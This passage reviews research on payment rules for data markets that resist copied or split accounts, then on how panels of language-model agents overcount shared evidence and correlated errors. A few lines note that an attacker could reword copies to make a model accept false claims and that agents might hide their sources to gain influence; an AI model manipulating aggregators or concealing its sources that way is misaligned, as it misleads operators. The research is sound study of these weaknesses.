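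In the example, the Shapley value with one account gives groups of zero, one and two rivals a weight of 1/3 each. Adding a second account changes the weights to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which violates the condition. The Banzhaf value's weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 with one or two accounts and fall to 3/16, 3/8 and 3/16 with three, so the condition holds.

The Robust Shapley value meets the condition by reducing the Shapley weights on small groups. The operator does not need to know who copied or how often. But the method also pays honest sellers less. If nobody copies in the example, the three sellers receive 1.5 each, and the operator must decide what to do with the remaining 1.5.

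Altering the copies slightly does not change these results much. Suppose an owner adds noise to disguise its copies, but each altered copy is still as useful to outsiders as the original and adds at most ε to a group that already contains another copy. An owner with k accounts then receives at most kε more than it would for exact copies. This bound is useful only if the altered copies add almost nothing new.

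#### Tests on trained models

Han and colleagues tested the payment rules on three classification tasks. One was predicting forest types from features such as elevation and slope, and the other two were recognising objects in collections of small images. They gave each of several honest sellers a portion of the data and let one more seller enter the same portion from a growing number of accounts. In the forest task, five honest sellers each held 1,000 data points.

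Measured contributions fell as groups grew, and those of the copies were close to zero in large groups, as the theory assumes. The copier's share of all payments rose under the Shapley value in every setting. Han and colleagues found that the Banzhaf and Robust Shapley values were resistant to copying. Leave-one-out results were erratic because each payment depends on a single comparison between two models, and chance in training can easily change the result.

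The plots show the copier's percentage of all payments, which is the share it would receive from an operator who rescales payments. By this measure, the Banzhaf value resisted copying better in the tests than in the game with identical datasets, where the copier's rescaled share rises to k/(k + 1). The honest sellers in the tests held different data, so copying diluted their credit less. In the table above, the rescaled Banzhaf payment also rises only from 2.00 to 2.18 before it falls. An operator cannot count on the same resistance in a market where many sellers offer the same public dataset.

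The theory also does not cover complementary data, which makes the game non-submodular. Leave-one-out values deter copying in every submodular game, but an owner of complementary data can multiply its payment by splitting its data among several identities.

### Paying less for similar data

Agarwal and colleagues' remedy is to keep the Shapley value but reduce the payments for data that resemble other data in the market. They multiply each account's Shapley value by

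exp(−λ × total similarity to all other accounts).

Similarity ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means the data are identical. One suggested measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. The parameter λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty.

In the paper's example, A and B sell the same data and λ is 1. With one account each, both receive 1/(2e), or about 0.18, instead of 1/2. If A adds a copy, every account is identical to two others, and A's two accounts together receive 2/(3e²), or about 0.09, which is about half of A's earlier payment. B's payment falls even more, from 0.18 to 0.045.

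A weaker penalty with λ = ln 2 (about 0.69) removes the incentive to copy, apart from small errors in the estimated Shapley values. No copy has a higher Shapley value than the original had before copying. An owner with k identical accounts therefore receives at most k × 2^(−(k−1)) times its original payment, and this factor never exceeds 1.

Simpler penalties can leave copying profitable. Suppose the operator divides each account's Shapley value by the number of accounts with the same data. If three sellers have identical data, each receives 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. If one of them opens a second account, each account receives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, and that seller's total rises from 1/9 to 1/8. This rule fails a test from Agarwal and colleagues, under which a penalty f(x), where x is the total similarity, is safe if (c + 1) × f(x + c) ≤ f(x) for any number c of extra copies.

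The exponential penalty deters copying by withholding money, much of it from honest sellers. Suppose 20 independent sellers offer data with a similarity of 0.5 between every pair. Each seller's total similarity to the others is 9.5, so with λ = ln 2 the sellers together receive about 0.14% of the revenue. Agarwal and colleagues leave open which robust rule would pay sellers the most. An operator who keeps the withheld revenue would profit from choosing a similarity measure under which data appear more alike.

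The penalty works only if the similarity measure gives copies a high score. Suppose A and B sell the same series of numbers, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A opens a second account and sells the same series with 5 added to every number. Most regression models include a constant term, so both versions work equally well in them. But the cosine similarity between the two versions is only about 0.2. With λ = ln 2, A's two accounts collect about 0.40 in total, compared with 0.25 for one honest account. The operator can prevent this trick by subtracting the mean from every series before comparing them, but A may find another change that the measure does not detect.

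*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek, 2019) describes this penalty as a heuristic and proposes another market whose payments are meant to withstand replication. Participants never receive each other's data, so buyers cannot resell it. According to Han and colleagues, every participant in this market must both buy and sell, which would exclude a store that only wants to sell its visitor counts.

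### Changing what counts as value

An operator can also keep the Shapley formula and change the value function v(S). *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson, 2023) studies markets for features, the columns of data that a model uses to make predictions. To calculate Shapley values, the operator has to decide what the model would predict if it knew only some of the features. The operator can infer the missing features from the known ones (*observation*) or replace them with values from their overall distribution, regardless of the known features (*intervention*). The paper shows that switching from observation to intervention makes the payments robust to replication. It also considers spiteful sellers, who copy data to reduce others' payments, and applies the market to wind power.

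A small linear regression shows why the choice matters. Suppose A and B each sell one feature with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the two features have a correlation of 1/2, and the buyer wants to predict their sum. The value of a group of features is the fraction of the sum's variance that a regression on those features explains.

Under observation, either feature alone explains 75%, because it also carries information about the other. The feature that joins first earns 0.75 and the other earns 0.25, so each seller receives 1/2 on average. If A adds a copy, at least one of its accounts joins before B in two-thirds of the joining orders. A then receives 2/3 × 0.75 + 1/3 × 0.25, or about 0.58, and its payment approaches 0.75 as it adds more copies.

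Under intervention, a feature's Shapley value in an ordinary linear regression is its coefficient in the full model, multiplied by its covariance with the target and divided by the target's variance. In the example, A's coefficient is 1, the covariance is 1.5 and the variance is 3, so A again receives 1/2. If A adds a copy, the coefficients of its two accounts still add up to 1, so A still receives 1/2 in total. B's payment doesn't change either, so a spiteful seller achieves nothing by copying its own feature.

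This result depends on A and B having different features. If their features are identical, the regression determines only the sum of the coefficients, not how to divide it between the sellers. Dividing it equally among the accounts again gives A a share of k/(k + 1). The result can also fail if the operator fits the model with ridge regression, a common method that adds a penalty based on the sum of the squared coefficients. Dividing a coefficient equally among k copies reduces its penalty to 1/k of the original, so copying can raise the feature's total coefficient and its owner's payment.

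Under intervention, a feature that the buyer needs can also earn nothing. Suppose A's sensor records the target plus interference of equal variance, and B's sensor records only the interference. With both features, the model can subtract the interference and predict the target perfectly. Without B's feature, the best model explains half of the target's variance. The interference has no covariance with the target, so B receives nothing and A receives the full value. Under observation, B would receive a quarter of the value.

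*Validation Free and Replication Robust Volume-Based Data Valuation* (Xu and colleagues, 2021) proposes ignoring accuracy and paying for the variety of the data. The method measures how much space a dataset's points cover, so the operator needs no test set. Burnat and Davidson describe it as robust to replication by design but point out that it does not address pure splits or paraphrased copies.

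A simplified version shows where these gaps come from. Suppose the operator divides the space of all possible photographs into cells and pays an account for each cell its photographs reach. An account earns nothing extra by submitting an exact copy of a photograph, because the copy falls into the same cell, but an altered copy may fall into a new cell and earn more. If an owner splits a large collection at random between two accounts, each half may reach almost as many cells as the whole collection. An operator who pays each account separately would then pay nearly twice as much for the same photographs. The measure can also reward useless data, since random noise may reach more cells than good photographs.

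### Paying for items instead of accounts

In 2025, Lee and colleagues introduced the *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, a rule that prevents an owner from gaining by merely dividing a fixed dataset in a new way. According to Burnat and Davidson, Lee and colleagues identified a "shell-company attack", in which a provider inflates the value of its data by splitting them among auxiliary identities.

A market can prevent the number of accounts a participant uses from affecting its payment by calculating a Shapley value for every item of data and paying each account the sum for its items. If A owns two items, B owns one, and all three are indispensable, A receives 2/3 of the total payment whether it has one account or two.

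The number of items a participant submits still affects its share. If A cuts one of its documents into two indispensable parts, it owns three of the four items and receives 3/4. If A and B each own a copy of the same item and A submits its copy twice, A's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, just as it did with copied accounts. Burnat and Davidson therefore see Lee and colleagues' rule as a complement to their own method, which groups copied and altered items into clusters before it calculates payments.

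## Paying for clusters of similar data instead of accounts

Burnat and Davidson keep Shapley-style payments but change what counts as a participant. In their *quotient semivalue mechanism*, the participants are clusters of similar data, and an account earns money only through the clusters that contain its data. ("Quotient" is the mathematical term for what remains when equivalent things count as one.) The operator proceeds as follows:

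1. It compares the submitted items and links any two that appear to have the same origin. The evidence can be a digital fingerprint, a watermark, a licence record, or a similarity score above a threshold θ (theta). An item may be a single example, a document or a whole batch of data.
2. It puts items in the same cluster if a chain of links connects them, even when the two ends of the chain have no direct link.
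3. It keeps a canonical representative of each cluster. For exact duplicates, this is a single copy. For items that are merely similar, it can be a fixed number of them, or all of them with training weights that add up to a fixed total.
4. It computes a semivalue for each cluster by training models on the representatives of different sets of clusters.
5. It divides each cluster's payment among the accounts that submitted items in it.

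The third step is necessary because ten copies of an example influence a trained model more than one copy does, whoever submitted them. Burnat and Davidson use the representatives only to calculate payments. If the operator trains its final model on everything it received, copies can still distort that model.

In the earlier example with three sellers, the first dataset to join adds 3 units of value, the second adds 2 and the third adds 1. A could raise its Shapley payment from 2 to 2.33 by opening a second account. The quotient mechanism groups A's two accounts into one cluster, so the game again has three participants. A's cluster receives 2, which is split into 1 for each account.

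### Dividing a cluster's payment

Dividing a cluster's payment equally among its accounts is safe as long as they all belong to the same owner. Suppose the operator mistakenly links A's data to B's and keeps all their items. The combined cluster adds 5 units if it joins before C and 3 if it joins after C, so its Shapley value is 4, and A and B receive 2 each. If A opens a second account with the same data, it holds two of the cluster's three accounts and collects 2.67. With a third account, it collects 3. Without clustering, A would have received 2.33 with two accounts and 2.50 with three, so clustering makes the attack more profitable in this case.

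If a cluster contains g accounts belonging to other owners, an owner who goes from one account to h accounts raises its share of the cluster from 1/(g + 1) to h/(g + h).

Equal division also appears in methods that use clusters to save computation. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) proposes a way to pay the sources of AI-written summaries. An exact Shapley calculation for eight product reviews needs 255 summaries, one for each non-empty set of reviews. Grouping the reviews into three clusters first reduces this to seven. Each cluster's value is then split evenly among its reviews, so a reviewer who shares a cluster with one rival could raise their share of its value from 1/2 to 3/4 by posting two more copies of their review.

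An operator can instead divide a cluster's payment in proportion to the number of distinct items each account contributed. If A and B each have 60 photographs in the cluster, with none in common, A receives half of the payment whether it submits its photographs once or ten times. This fails when A and B independently hold the same 60 photographs. If the operator splits the credit for each photograph equally among the accounts that submitted it, A can submit the photographs from two accounts and again receive 2/3 of the payment. Dividing the payment by owner would prevent this, but the operator would have to know who owns each account.

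### What the mechanism guarantees

Burnat and Davidson prove that an attack leaves its owner's total payment exactly unchanged under two conditions:

- *Quotient stability*: the attack changes neither the clusters nor their representatives.
- *False-name neutrality*: the owner's accounts together keep the share of each cluster that its single account had.

In the proof, the first condition keeps each cluster's semivalue constant, because that value depends only on the clusters and their representatives. The second condition keeps the owner's share of each cluster constant, so the owner's total payment cannot change. The result holds for every semivalue, including the Shapley value. It is consistent with the impossibility theorem for Shapley payments because the operator now uses evidence about the data or their owners and no longer pays each account its own Shapley value.

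A similarity threshold cannot guarantee the first condition, since an owner may alter a copy enough to escape detection. For imperfect evidence, Burnat and Davidson give an upper bound on the owner's gain:

A + L + D + 2Kη.

- A is the *allocation leakage*, the amount the owner gains because its accounts take a larger share of a cluster than its single account did. In the example with the mistaken link, it is 0.67.
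- L is the value of *escaped clusters*, which contain the owner's altered copies but which the operator has failed to link to the originals.
- D is the *drift*, the change in the value of existing clusters when an attack alters their representatives. This can happen if the operator keeps ten items per cluster and altered copies displace some of the originals.
- 2Kη covers estimation error, where K is the number of clusters and η (eta) is the largest error in any cluster's estimated semivalue. With ten clusters and errors of up to $1, this term is $20. Halving η takes about four times as many samples.

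Burnat and Davidson also bound the expected size of L. If an owner submits 60 altered copies, each has at most a 5% chance of escaping, and no cluster ever adds more than $2, then L is at most $6 on average. An operator can check such figures in simulated attacks but cannot calculate A or L in a live market, because both depend on which accounts share an owner.

### Tests with known owners

To test the mechanism, Burnat and Davidson built the benchmark DataMarket-Gym. In the main experiment, eight providers each own 60 synthetic examples from four classes, and the operator pays them for the test accuracy of a simple classifier. One provider either divides its examples among three accounts or enters duplicates from extra accounts. The table shows that provider's average manipulation gain over 50 runs with different random seeds. "Oracle" means the operator knows the true owners.

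| Payment rule | Pure three-way split | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Equal payment per account | 2.40 | 2.39 |
| Equal payment per example | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Shapley | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Banzhaf, not rescaled | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Quotient Shapley, similarity of at least 0.99 | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Quotient Shapley, records of each item's source | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Quotient Shapley, oracle | 1.00 | 0.96 |

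The similarity threshold works as well against duplicates as knowing the owners does. Slightly altered duplicates gave the same results under every Shapley-based rule. Burnat and Davidson attribute the gap between 0.96 and 1, which works against the attacker, to noise in the estimates, but the gap is about four standard errors, so it may have another cause.

Measuring similarity does not help against the pure split, which leaves no duplicates to link. Source records do not help either unless they identify the provider or its licence, because they otherwise connect a copy to its original but not two originals from the same provider.

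The Banzhaf value deterred both attacks without any clustering. An operator who does not have to pay out the full value might prefer it, although it can reward splits into three or more accounts in other games. The leave-one-out results are too noisy to support a conclusion, with standard errors of 0.36 and 0.46.

The operator could also charge a fee for each account. In the benchmark, a second account raised the attacker's Shapley payment by 37%, and further accounts added less. A fee of about 37% of an honest provider's payment would have removed the average profit from splitting. But an operator who cannot recognise extra accounts has to charge everyone, so honest providers would lose more than a third of their income.

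### False merges

An operator forming clusters can fail to link items with the same origin (a *false split*) or link items with different origins (a *false merge*). Burnat and Davidson tested both errors by adding them at random to the oracle's links. They divided each cluster's payment equally among its accounts. The attacker submitted slightly altered duplicates, which gave it a gain of 1.71 under plain Shapley payments.

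| Error rate | Gain with false splits only | Gain with false merges only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 1.43 |
| 20% | 1.02 | 1.89 |
| 40% | 1.13 | 2.46 |

With a false-merge rate of 20%, the operator would have done better not to cluster. False merges do so much harm partly because links form chains. Eight accounts make 28 pairs, so if each pair has a 5% chance of a false link, the operator should expect 1.4 false links. If one false link connects A to B and another connects B to C, all three accounts end up in the same cluster.

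Much of the damage comes from equal division. In a separate comparison with a false-merge rate of 20%, dividing by the number of examples instead of equally reduced the gain from 1.80 to 1.38, and from 1.82 to 0.84 against a pure three-way split. The example counts closely matched the true owners in these tests, and Burnat and Davidson do not claim that counting is the best rule in every market.

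They also drew each error independently. A real similarity measure would err mostly among providers with similar data, so an operator cannot use the table to estimate its own risk.

### Choosing the similarity threshold

The right threshold varies between datasets. Burnat and Davidson ran further tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and AG News, a set of news articles. Four providers held 50 examples each. A pretrained network turned every example into a list of numbers, and the operator compared these lists by cosine similarity.

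On CIFAR-10 photographs, thresholds of 0.90 and above reduced the gain from altered duplicates to 1.00. On AG News articles, thresholds of 0.90 and below had the same effect, while thresholds of 0.95 and above left a gain of 1.78, slightly more than the 1.72 under plain Shapley payments. An operator who chose 0.95 based on the photographs would have had no protection for the articles.

This reversal arises from the size of the noise relative to the data. Burnat and Davidson created altered duplicates by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each number. An article's list has 384 numbers and, as a vector, a length of 1. The noise has a length of about 0.02 × √384 = 0.39, which lowers the similarity between the copy and the original to about 0.93. For a photograph, the noise has a similar length, 0.45, but the list has a length of about 28, so the similarity stays above 0.999.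 A threshold of 0.95 therefore detects the altered photographs but misses the altered articles. The tests contained no reworded articles or cropped photographs, which may behave differently.

The threshold also has a lower limit, below which the operator starts to link honest providers. Burnat and Davidson estimate it by simulating how often chains of links connect different providers. The usable range is 0.88 to 1.00 for CIFAR-10 and 0.84 to 0.92 for AG News. An attacker can close that range by altering its data more. On AG News, about 60% more noise would push altered copies below 0.84, and no threshold would then catch them without also merging many honest providers.

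Burnat and Davidson tested their method for predicting the range on two more collections. They had used one, the IMDB film reviews, to calibrate the method, so only STL-10, another collection of photographs, was an independent test. They predicted a lower limit of 0.78 for STL-10. The attacker's gain was 1.70 at a threshold of 0.75 and 1.00 from 0.80 upwards. But plain Shapley payments also gave a gain of 1.00, so the attack was already unprofitable without clustering. The test supports the prediction of when clustering does harm, but provides no independent evidence that the predicted range stops an otherwise profitable attack.

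The paper is a preprint, and its main experiments use at most 480 examples. Commercial training sets are far larger and have many more honest providers whose data the similarity measure could put in the wrong cluster.

### Shell companies and payment by item

Pure splits can be profitable even when data are not complementary. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studies the common practice of treating each provider's whole dataset as one participant. This practice makes shell-company attacks profitable.

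Suppose the first item of data adds 4 units of value, the second adds 2 and the third adds 1. A owns two items and B owns one. A adds 6 if it joins first and 3 if it joins second, so A receives the average, 4.5, and B receives the remaining 2.5. If A sells its items from separate accounts, each of the three accounts receives 2.33, which raises A's total to 4.67.

Lee and colleagues prove that splitting raises the expected payment whenever the learning curve meets a *prudence* condition. Let U(s) be the average value of s items drawn from the same source. The condition is

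U(s + 3) − 3U(s + 2) + 3U(s + 1) − U(s) > 0.

The condition holds for a curve on which each item adds less than the one before and these drops get smaller, as they often do in machine learning. In the example, the left-hand side is 7 − 18 + 12 − 0 = 1.

To block the attack, Lee and colleagues introduce an axiom called *faithfulness*, which requires that a group's payment not depend on how the owners of the remaining data divide it into groups. If A splits its dataset across several accounts, B's payment must therefore stay the same. The total is fixed, so A's accounts must together receive what A's single account did. Lee and colleagues also adapt the usual Shapley axioms to groups and prove that the only rule satisfying all the axioms is to pay each group the sum of its items' Shapley values.

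In the example, this rule pays A 4.67 and B 2.33 from the start. It removes A's incentive to split by paying A what a complete split would have earned, but B receives less as a result.

Lee and colleagues also tested the rule on royalties for AI-generated images. They trained the image generator Stable Diffusion further on 30 logos from each of four brands, then split Google's logos into two accounts, one with 20 logos and one with 10, and did the same with Sprite's. Under the usual group rule, Google and Sprite received higher royalty shares than Vodafone for images the generator made when asked for a Vodafone logo. Under the faithful rule, the shares barely changed after the split.

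An owner can still gain from copies under the faithful rule, so Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates before calculating payments. They consider a general defense against copying and shell companies together an open problem. Clustering could handle the duplicates. The operator would cluster individual items, compute a Shapley value for each cluster and add up each account's shares.

This combination might also correct the quotient mechanism's poor result for pure splits. In the image and text tests, four honest providers formed four clusters, and when one of them split into three accounts, the number rose to six. Each account's data counted as one block unless the operator linked it to another. If every item has its own cluster, dividing the items among accounts changes neither the clusters nor their representatives. The exact guarantee then covers pure splits without knowledge of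 the owners, provided no cluster mixes different owners' items. Burnat and Davidson propose combining the two methods but have not tested the combination.

Computation is one obstacle, because the main experiment would have 480 participants instead of eight. With Lee and colleagues' approximation method, the number of models to train grows linearly with the number of items, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the same accuracy, the number would grow quadratically if the operator estimated each item's value separately and added up the results.

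### Who bears the cost of similar data

Clustering lowers the payments of honest providers whose data resemble each other. How much they lose depends on whether their data are really redundant. Suppose that A and B independently collected identical data in the market with three sellers, so that the total value is 5. Plain Shapley payments give A and B 1.33 each and C 2.33. If the operator merges A and B into one cluster, that cluster and C receive 2.5 each, so A and B get 1.25 each. They lose about 6% of their income, which goes to C.

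The loss is larger if A's and B's data are only similar and the operator keeps just one of the two datasets. The total value then drops from 6 to 5, with A and B receiving 1.25 each instead of 2, and C receiving 2.5 instead of 2. The buyer may also get a worse model if the operator trains the final version on the representatives. A and B would still have received 2 each if the operator had kept all the items in the merged cluster. An operator that expects false merges should therefore avoid representatives that discard data, even though altered copies could affect the model more if everything is kept.

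Burnat and Davidson prove a limit on these distortions. If clustering changes the value of every possible set of clusters by at most Δ (delta), no cluster's semivalue changes by more than 2Δ. This limit applies to the difference between a cluster's payment and the combined payment its members should have received, so a provider can still receive too small a share within its cluster.

Providers who cover the same subject are the most likely to be clustered together by mistake. Two news agencies that report on the same speech may publish similar articles without copying from each other. If the operator lowers the similarity threshold to catch paraphrases, it is more likely to put both agencies in one cluster. Clone-robust weights for forecasts involve the same trade-off.

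*Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) describes a *copier attack*, in which one participant takes part of another's payment by copying their work. The quotient mechanism doesn't prevent this theft because its guarantee covers only manipulations of an owner's own data. If B's cluster is worth 2 and a thief enters B's data from one account, equal division gives the thief 1. With nine accounts, the thief receives 1.8 and B receives 0.2.

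An operator who knows which data came first can protect B by changing the Shapley formula. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) averages only over joining orders that respect a given precedence, for example that originals join before data derived from them. An exact copy then always joins after its original, so it adds nothing and earns nothing. A second provider who collected the same data independently doesn't have to join after the first, so the two can still share the payment equally. The operator can also give some participants more weight than others, for example because it trusts them more.

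Burnat and Davidson recommend this approach when provenance records are reliable, and clustering when the operator cannot tell which item came from which. They also suggest applying the precedence rule to clusters instead of individual items. But the rule does not verify precedence, so a thief who can forge the records could place its copy ahead of B's original, and B would earn nothing.

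## Panels of language-model agents that read the same source

A panel can count the same evidence several times even when no one is attacking it. A system may send one document to ten agents, collect ten similar answers, and treat their agreement as confirmation. All ten agents may belong to the operator, who gains nothing from the repetition and may not notice it. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) gives the example of three analysts who predict that a firm will default. Their agreement is strong evidence if one has read the firm's accounts, another has its bank payment data and the third has interviewed its suppliers. It is much weaker evidence if all three relied on the same credit-rating report, however different their arguments sound.

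Bara defines an *epistemic Sybil* as a report that adds no information about the truth given the reports already held. Someone who knew the earlier reports, and how all the reports were produced, would not change their belief after reading the new one, whatever it contained. If one agent estimates a company's revenue and another translates that estimate into French, the translation is an epistemic Sybil for an operator who already has the original, but it would inform an operator who had never received it. The definition does not depend on wording or ownership, so an honest agent can produce an epistemic Sybil by accident.

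A second report on the same document can add information, because its agent may have used a footnote that the first agent missed. Even a paraphrase can add information if the model corrects a mistake using knowledge from its training. But if agents draw only on the document, all their reports together cannot contain more information about the truth than the document does.

### Two identical answers

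Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false, and two agents each judge such statements correctly 70% of the time. Both answer "true". If the second agent copied the first, its answer adds nothing, and the right belief is 0.70. If the agents err independently, both answer "true" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 when the statement is true and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 when it is false. The right belief is then

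0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.845.

The operator sees the same two answers in both cases, so a rule that uses only the answers must return the same belief in both and be wrong in at least one. The best compromise is the midpoint, 0.772, which is off by 0.072 in each case. Choosing a belief at random cannot bring the expected error below 0.072 in both cases at once. Bara proves the corresponding result for every accuracy between 50% and 100%, assuming that the operator knows the accuracy.

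An operator can still be right on average if it knows how common copying is. Suppose half of all pairs are copies. Copies always agree, while independent agents with 70% accuracy agree only 58% of the time, so agreement is a sign of copying. After two "true" answers, the operator should assign a probability of about 0.753 to the claim being true. This figure depends on the assumed rate of copying, and an attacker can change the actual rate.

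An unbroken record of agreement on past answers would also expose copies, since two independent agents would have only a 0.4% chance of agreeing on ten unrelated statements in a row. But agents that usually work separately may happen to find the same web page for one question, and their past answers would not show that they shared a source. Similarity-based weights for forecasts have the same limitation.

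### What one document can contribute

Reports on a single document need a discount, but counting them all as one report can be too harsh. Suppose the figure in a document differs from the truth by a random error with a standard deviation of σ = 50, and each agent misreads the document by a further random error with a standard deviation of ν = 70. The variances add up, so a single reading has an error variance of σ² + ν². If the operator averages m readings, the agents' own errors partly cancel, but the document's error is the same in every reading. The variance of the average is

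σ² + ν²/m.

However many agents read the document, this never falls below σ².

Agents that run on the same model may also misread the document in the same way. Let γ (gamma) be the correlation between their reading errors. Each reading error then has a common part with variance γν² and an individual part with variance (1 − γ)ν². Only the individual part shrinks when the operator takes an average, so the variance becomes

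σ² + γν² + (1 − γ)ν²/m.

It now stays above σ² + γν². The table shows the standard deviation of the average's error in each case.

| Readings | One document, independent reading errors | One document, reading errors correlated at 0.7 | Separate documents, all errors independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 86 | 86 |
| 4 | 61 | 79 | 43 |
| 16 | 53 | 78 | 22 |
| 32 | 52 | 77 | 15 |
| Limit for very many | 50 | 77 | 0 |

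The same result can be expressed as an *effective number* of reports. Let v be the error variance of one report and ρ (rho) the correlation between the total errors of any two. The average of m reports has a variance of v × (1 + ρ(m − 1))/m, while the average of n independent reports has a variance of v/n. The two are equal when

n = m/(1 + ρ(m − 1)).

With independent reading errors, ρ in the example is 2,500/7,400, or about 0.34, and 32 readings are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones. With correlated reading errors, ρ is about 0.80, and they are equivalent to only 1.24. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. Bara takes the formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 book *Survey Sampling* and shows that it is exact when errors are normally distributed with equal variances and equal correlations. For other errors, it is an approximation.

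### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Bara tested these predictions with more than 20,000 calls to one small language model from Anthropic's Haiku class. The model read short memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies. Each memo gave one business segment's revenue directly, a second segment's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth over the previous quarter. The model had to work out the total. Bara drew the true revenues from a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, then gave each memo a random error with a standard deviation of 50. Because the companies were fictional, the model could not have learned about them in training, and its guesses without a memo bore little relation to the true revenues.

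Bara used 100 companies to estimate the size of the errors and another 300 for the main tests. One aggregation rule treated all reports as independent. With a single report per company, its 95% intervals contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports on the same memo, they contained it only 26.3% of the time. The rule assumed that the error of the 32-report average had a standard deviation of about 16, but it was actually about 87.

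In a second test, Bara kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos. When all 16 reports came from one memo, the intervals from the rule that treated reports as independent contained the truth 40.0% of the time, compared with 86.0% for a rule given information about which reports shared a memo. When each report came from its own memo, both rules reached 92.7%. The overconfidence therefore came from treating reports with a common source as independent, not from the number of reports.

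The rule that was given the sources was also somewhat overconfident when reports shared a memo, because it assumed that the model's reading errors were independent. On the 100 calibration companies, those errors had a correlation of 0.719. When Bara added this correlation to the rule, its intervals contained the truth 94.0% to 95.3% of the time for every number of reports from 1 to 32.

Bara fixed the design and thresholds of the tests on report count and source count before collecting their data. The correction for correlated reading errors was part of the theory from the start, but the test of it was exploratory because Bara decided to run it only after the simpler rule had failed. The estimate of 0.719 came from separate companies, so Bara did not fit it to the test results, but a new experiment is still needed to confirm that the correction works.

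All these results come from one model and one kind of synthetic memo. The model was poor at arithmetic, and its reading errors were larger than the errors in the memos. A model that never misread a memo would return the same figure every time, so 32 reports would count as one. A model that read more accurately would therefore improve each report without making repeated readings more independent.

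### Similar wording and common origin

A system could try to detect repeated evidence by grouping reports with similar text. Bara tested one such rule on 200 more companies, each with four reports that came from either one memo or four. After the model had given each estimate, a program left the estimate unchanged but replaced the explanation with a standard text, so that the four explanations for each company were either similar or dissimilar.

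Making the wording dissimilar raised the average number of groups by 1.425, while using four memos instead of one raised it by only 0.040 (95% interval −0.045 to 0.120). Bara also tried every possible similarity threshold. At each one, the rule either grouped together at least 84.6% of the similarly worded pairs from different memos or separated at least 84.6% of the differently worded pairs from the same memo.

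Bara had fixed this design in advance too, but it largely explains the near-zero effect of origin. The program wrote its standard texts without reading the model's explanations, which removed any clues about the memo in them. Bara describes the experiment as a stress test. It shows that rewording can mislead a grouping rule, but it does not measure how well such rules work on ordinary reports.

### When the sources are known

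An operator could discount the agents' reports correctly if it had a reliable record of which documents each agent read and knew how strongly the reports depend on one another. Reports based on different documents may still be dependent, since two datasets may sample the same population. If agents gain influence by having independent evidence, they have a reason to hide what they read, so the operator needs to authenticate the record.

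Often another language model reads all the reports and forms the final conclusion. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested whether such a model counts shared evidence correctly when the prompt fully describes the dependence. In each of 2,976 artificial cases, two sources produced three reports each, and every report was right with probability 0.65. The table shows the weight that three agreeing reports from one source should get and the weight that two models gave them, where one independent report has a weight of 1.

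| Correlation within a source | Correct weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | close to correct | 2.91 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was about as accurate as Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three exact copies almost like three independent reports, even though the prompt gave the correlation.

A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues found that this helped Haiku when the reports were copies but hurt it when they were independent. It also hurt the two stronger models when three reports shared a source label but erred independently. Those models followed the instruction and discarded useful reports, and their beliefs were typically off by about 0.21. An operator should therefore give the instruction only if they know that reports from the same source are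 nearly redundant, or that the model would otherwise overcount them badly.

Some models ignore information about sources. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), two locally run models accepted far more false claims about invented people when the number of reports rose from one to three, and a note that the copies had a single source made no difference to either model. Gemini 2.5 Pro did take such notes into account. Without a note, it accepted 100% of claims with three differently worded reports and 76% of those with three identical copies, so an attacker could gain by rewording the copies.

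### Different models with the same mistakes

Different language models make many of the same mistakes, so replacing ten copies of one model with ten different models does not produce ten independent opinions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different developers and had different architectures.

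Several studies have since measured error correlations that can be turned into effective numbers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked models how pairs of sentences relate logically, such as whether one contradicts the other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models pick the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used models to check product labels for online shops, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared probability forecasts on 568 questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked models for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up.

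| Study | Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 smaller open-weight models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 |
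| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from different models | 0.59 | 1.7 |

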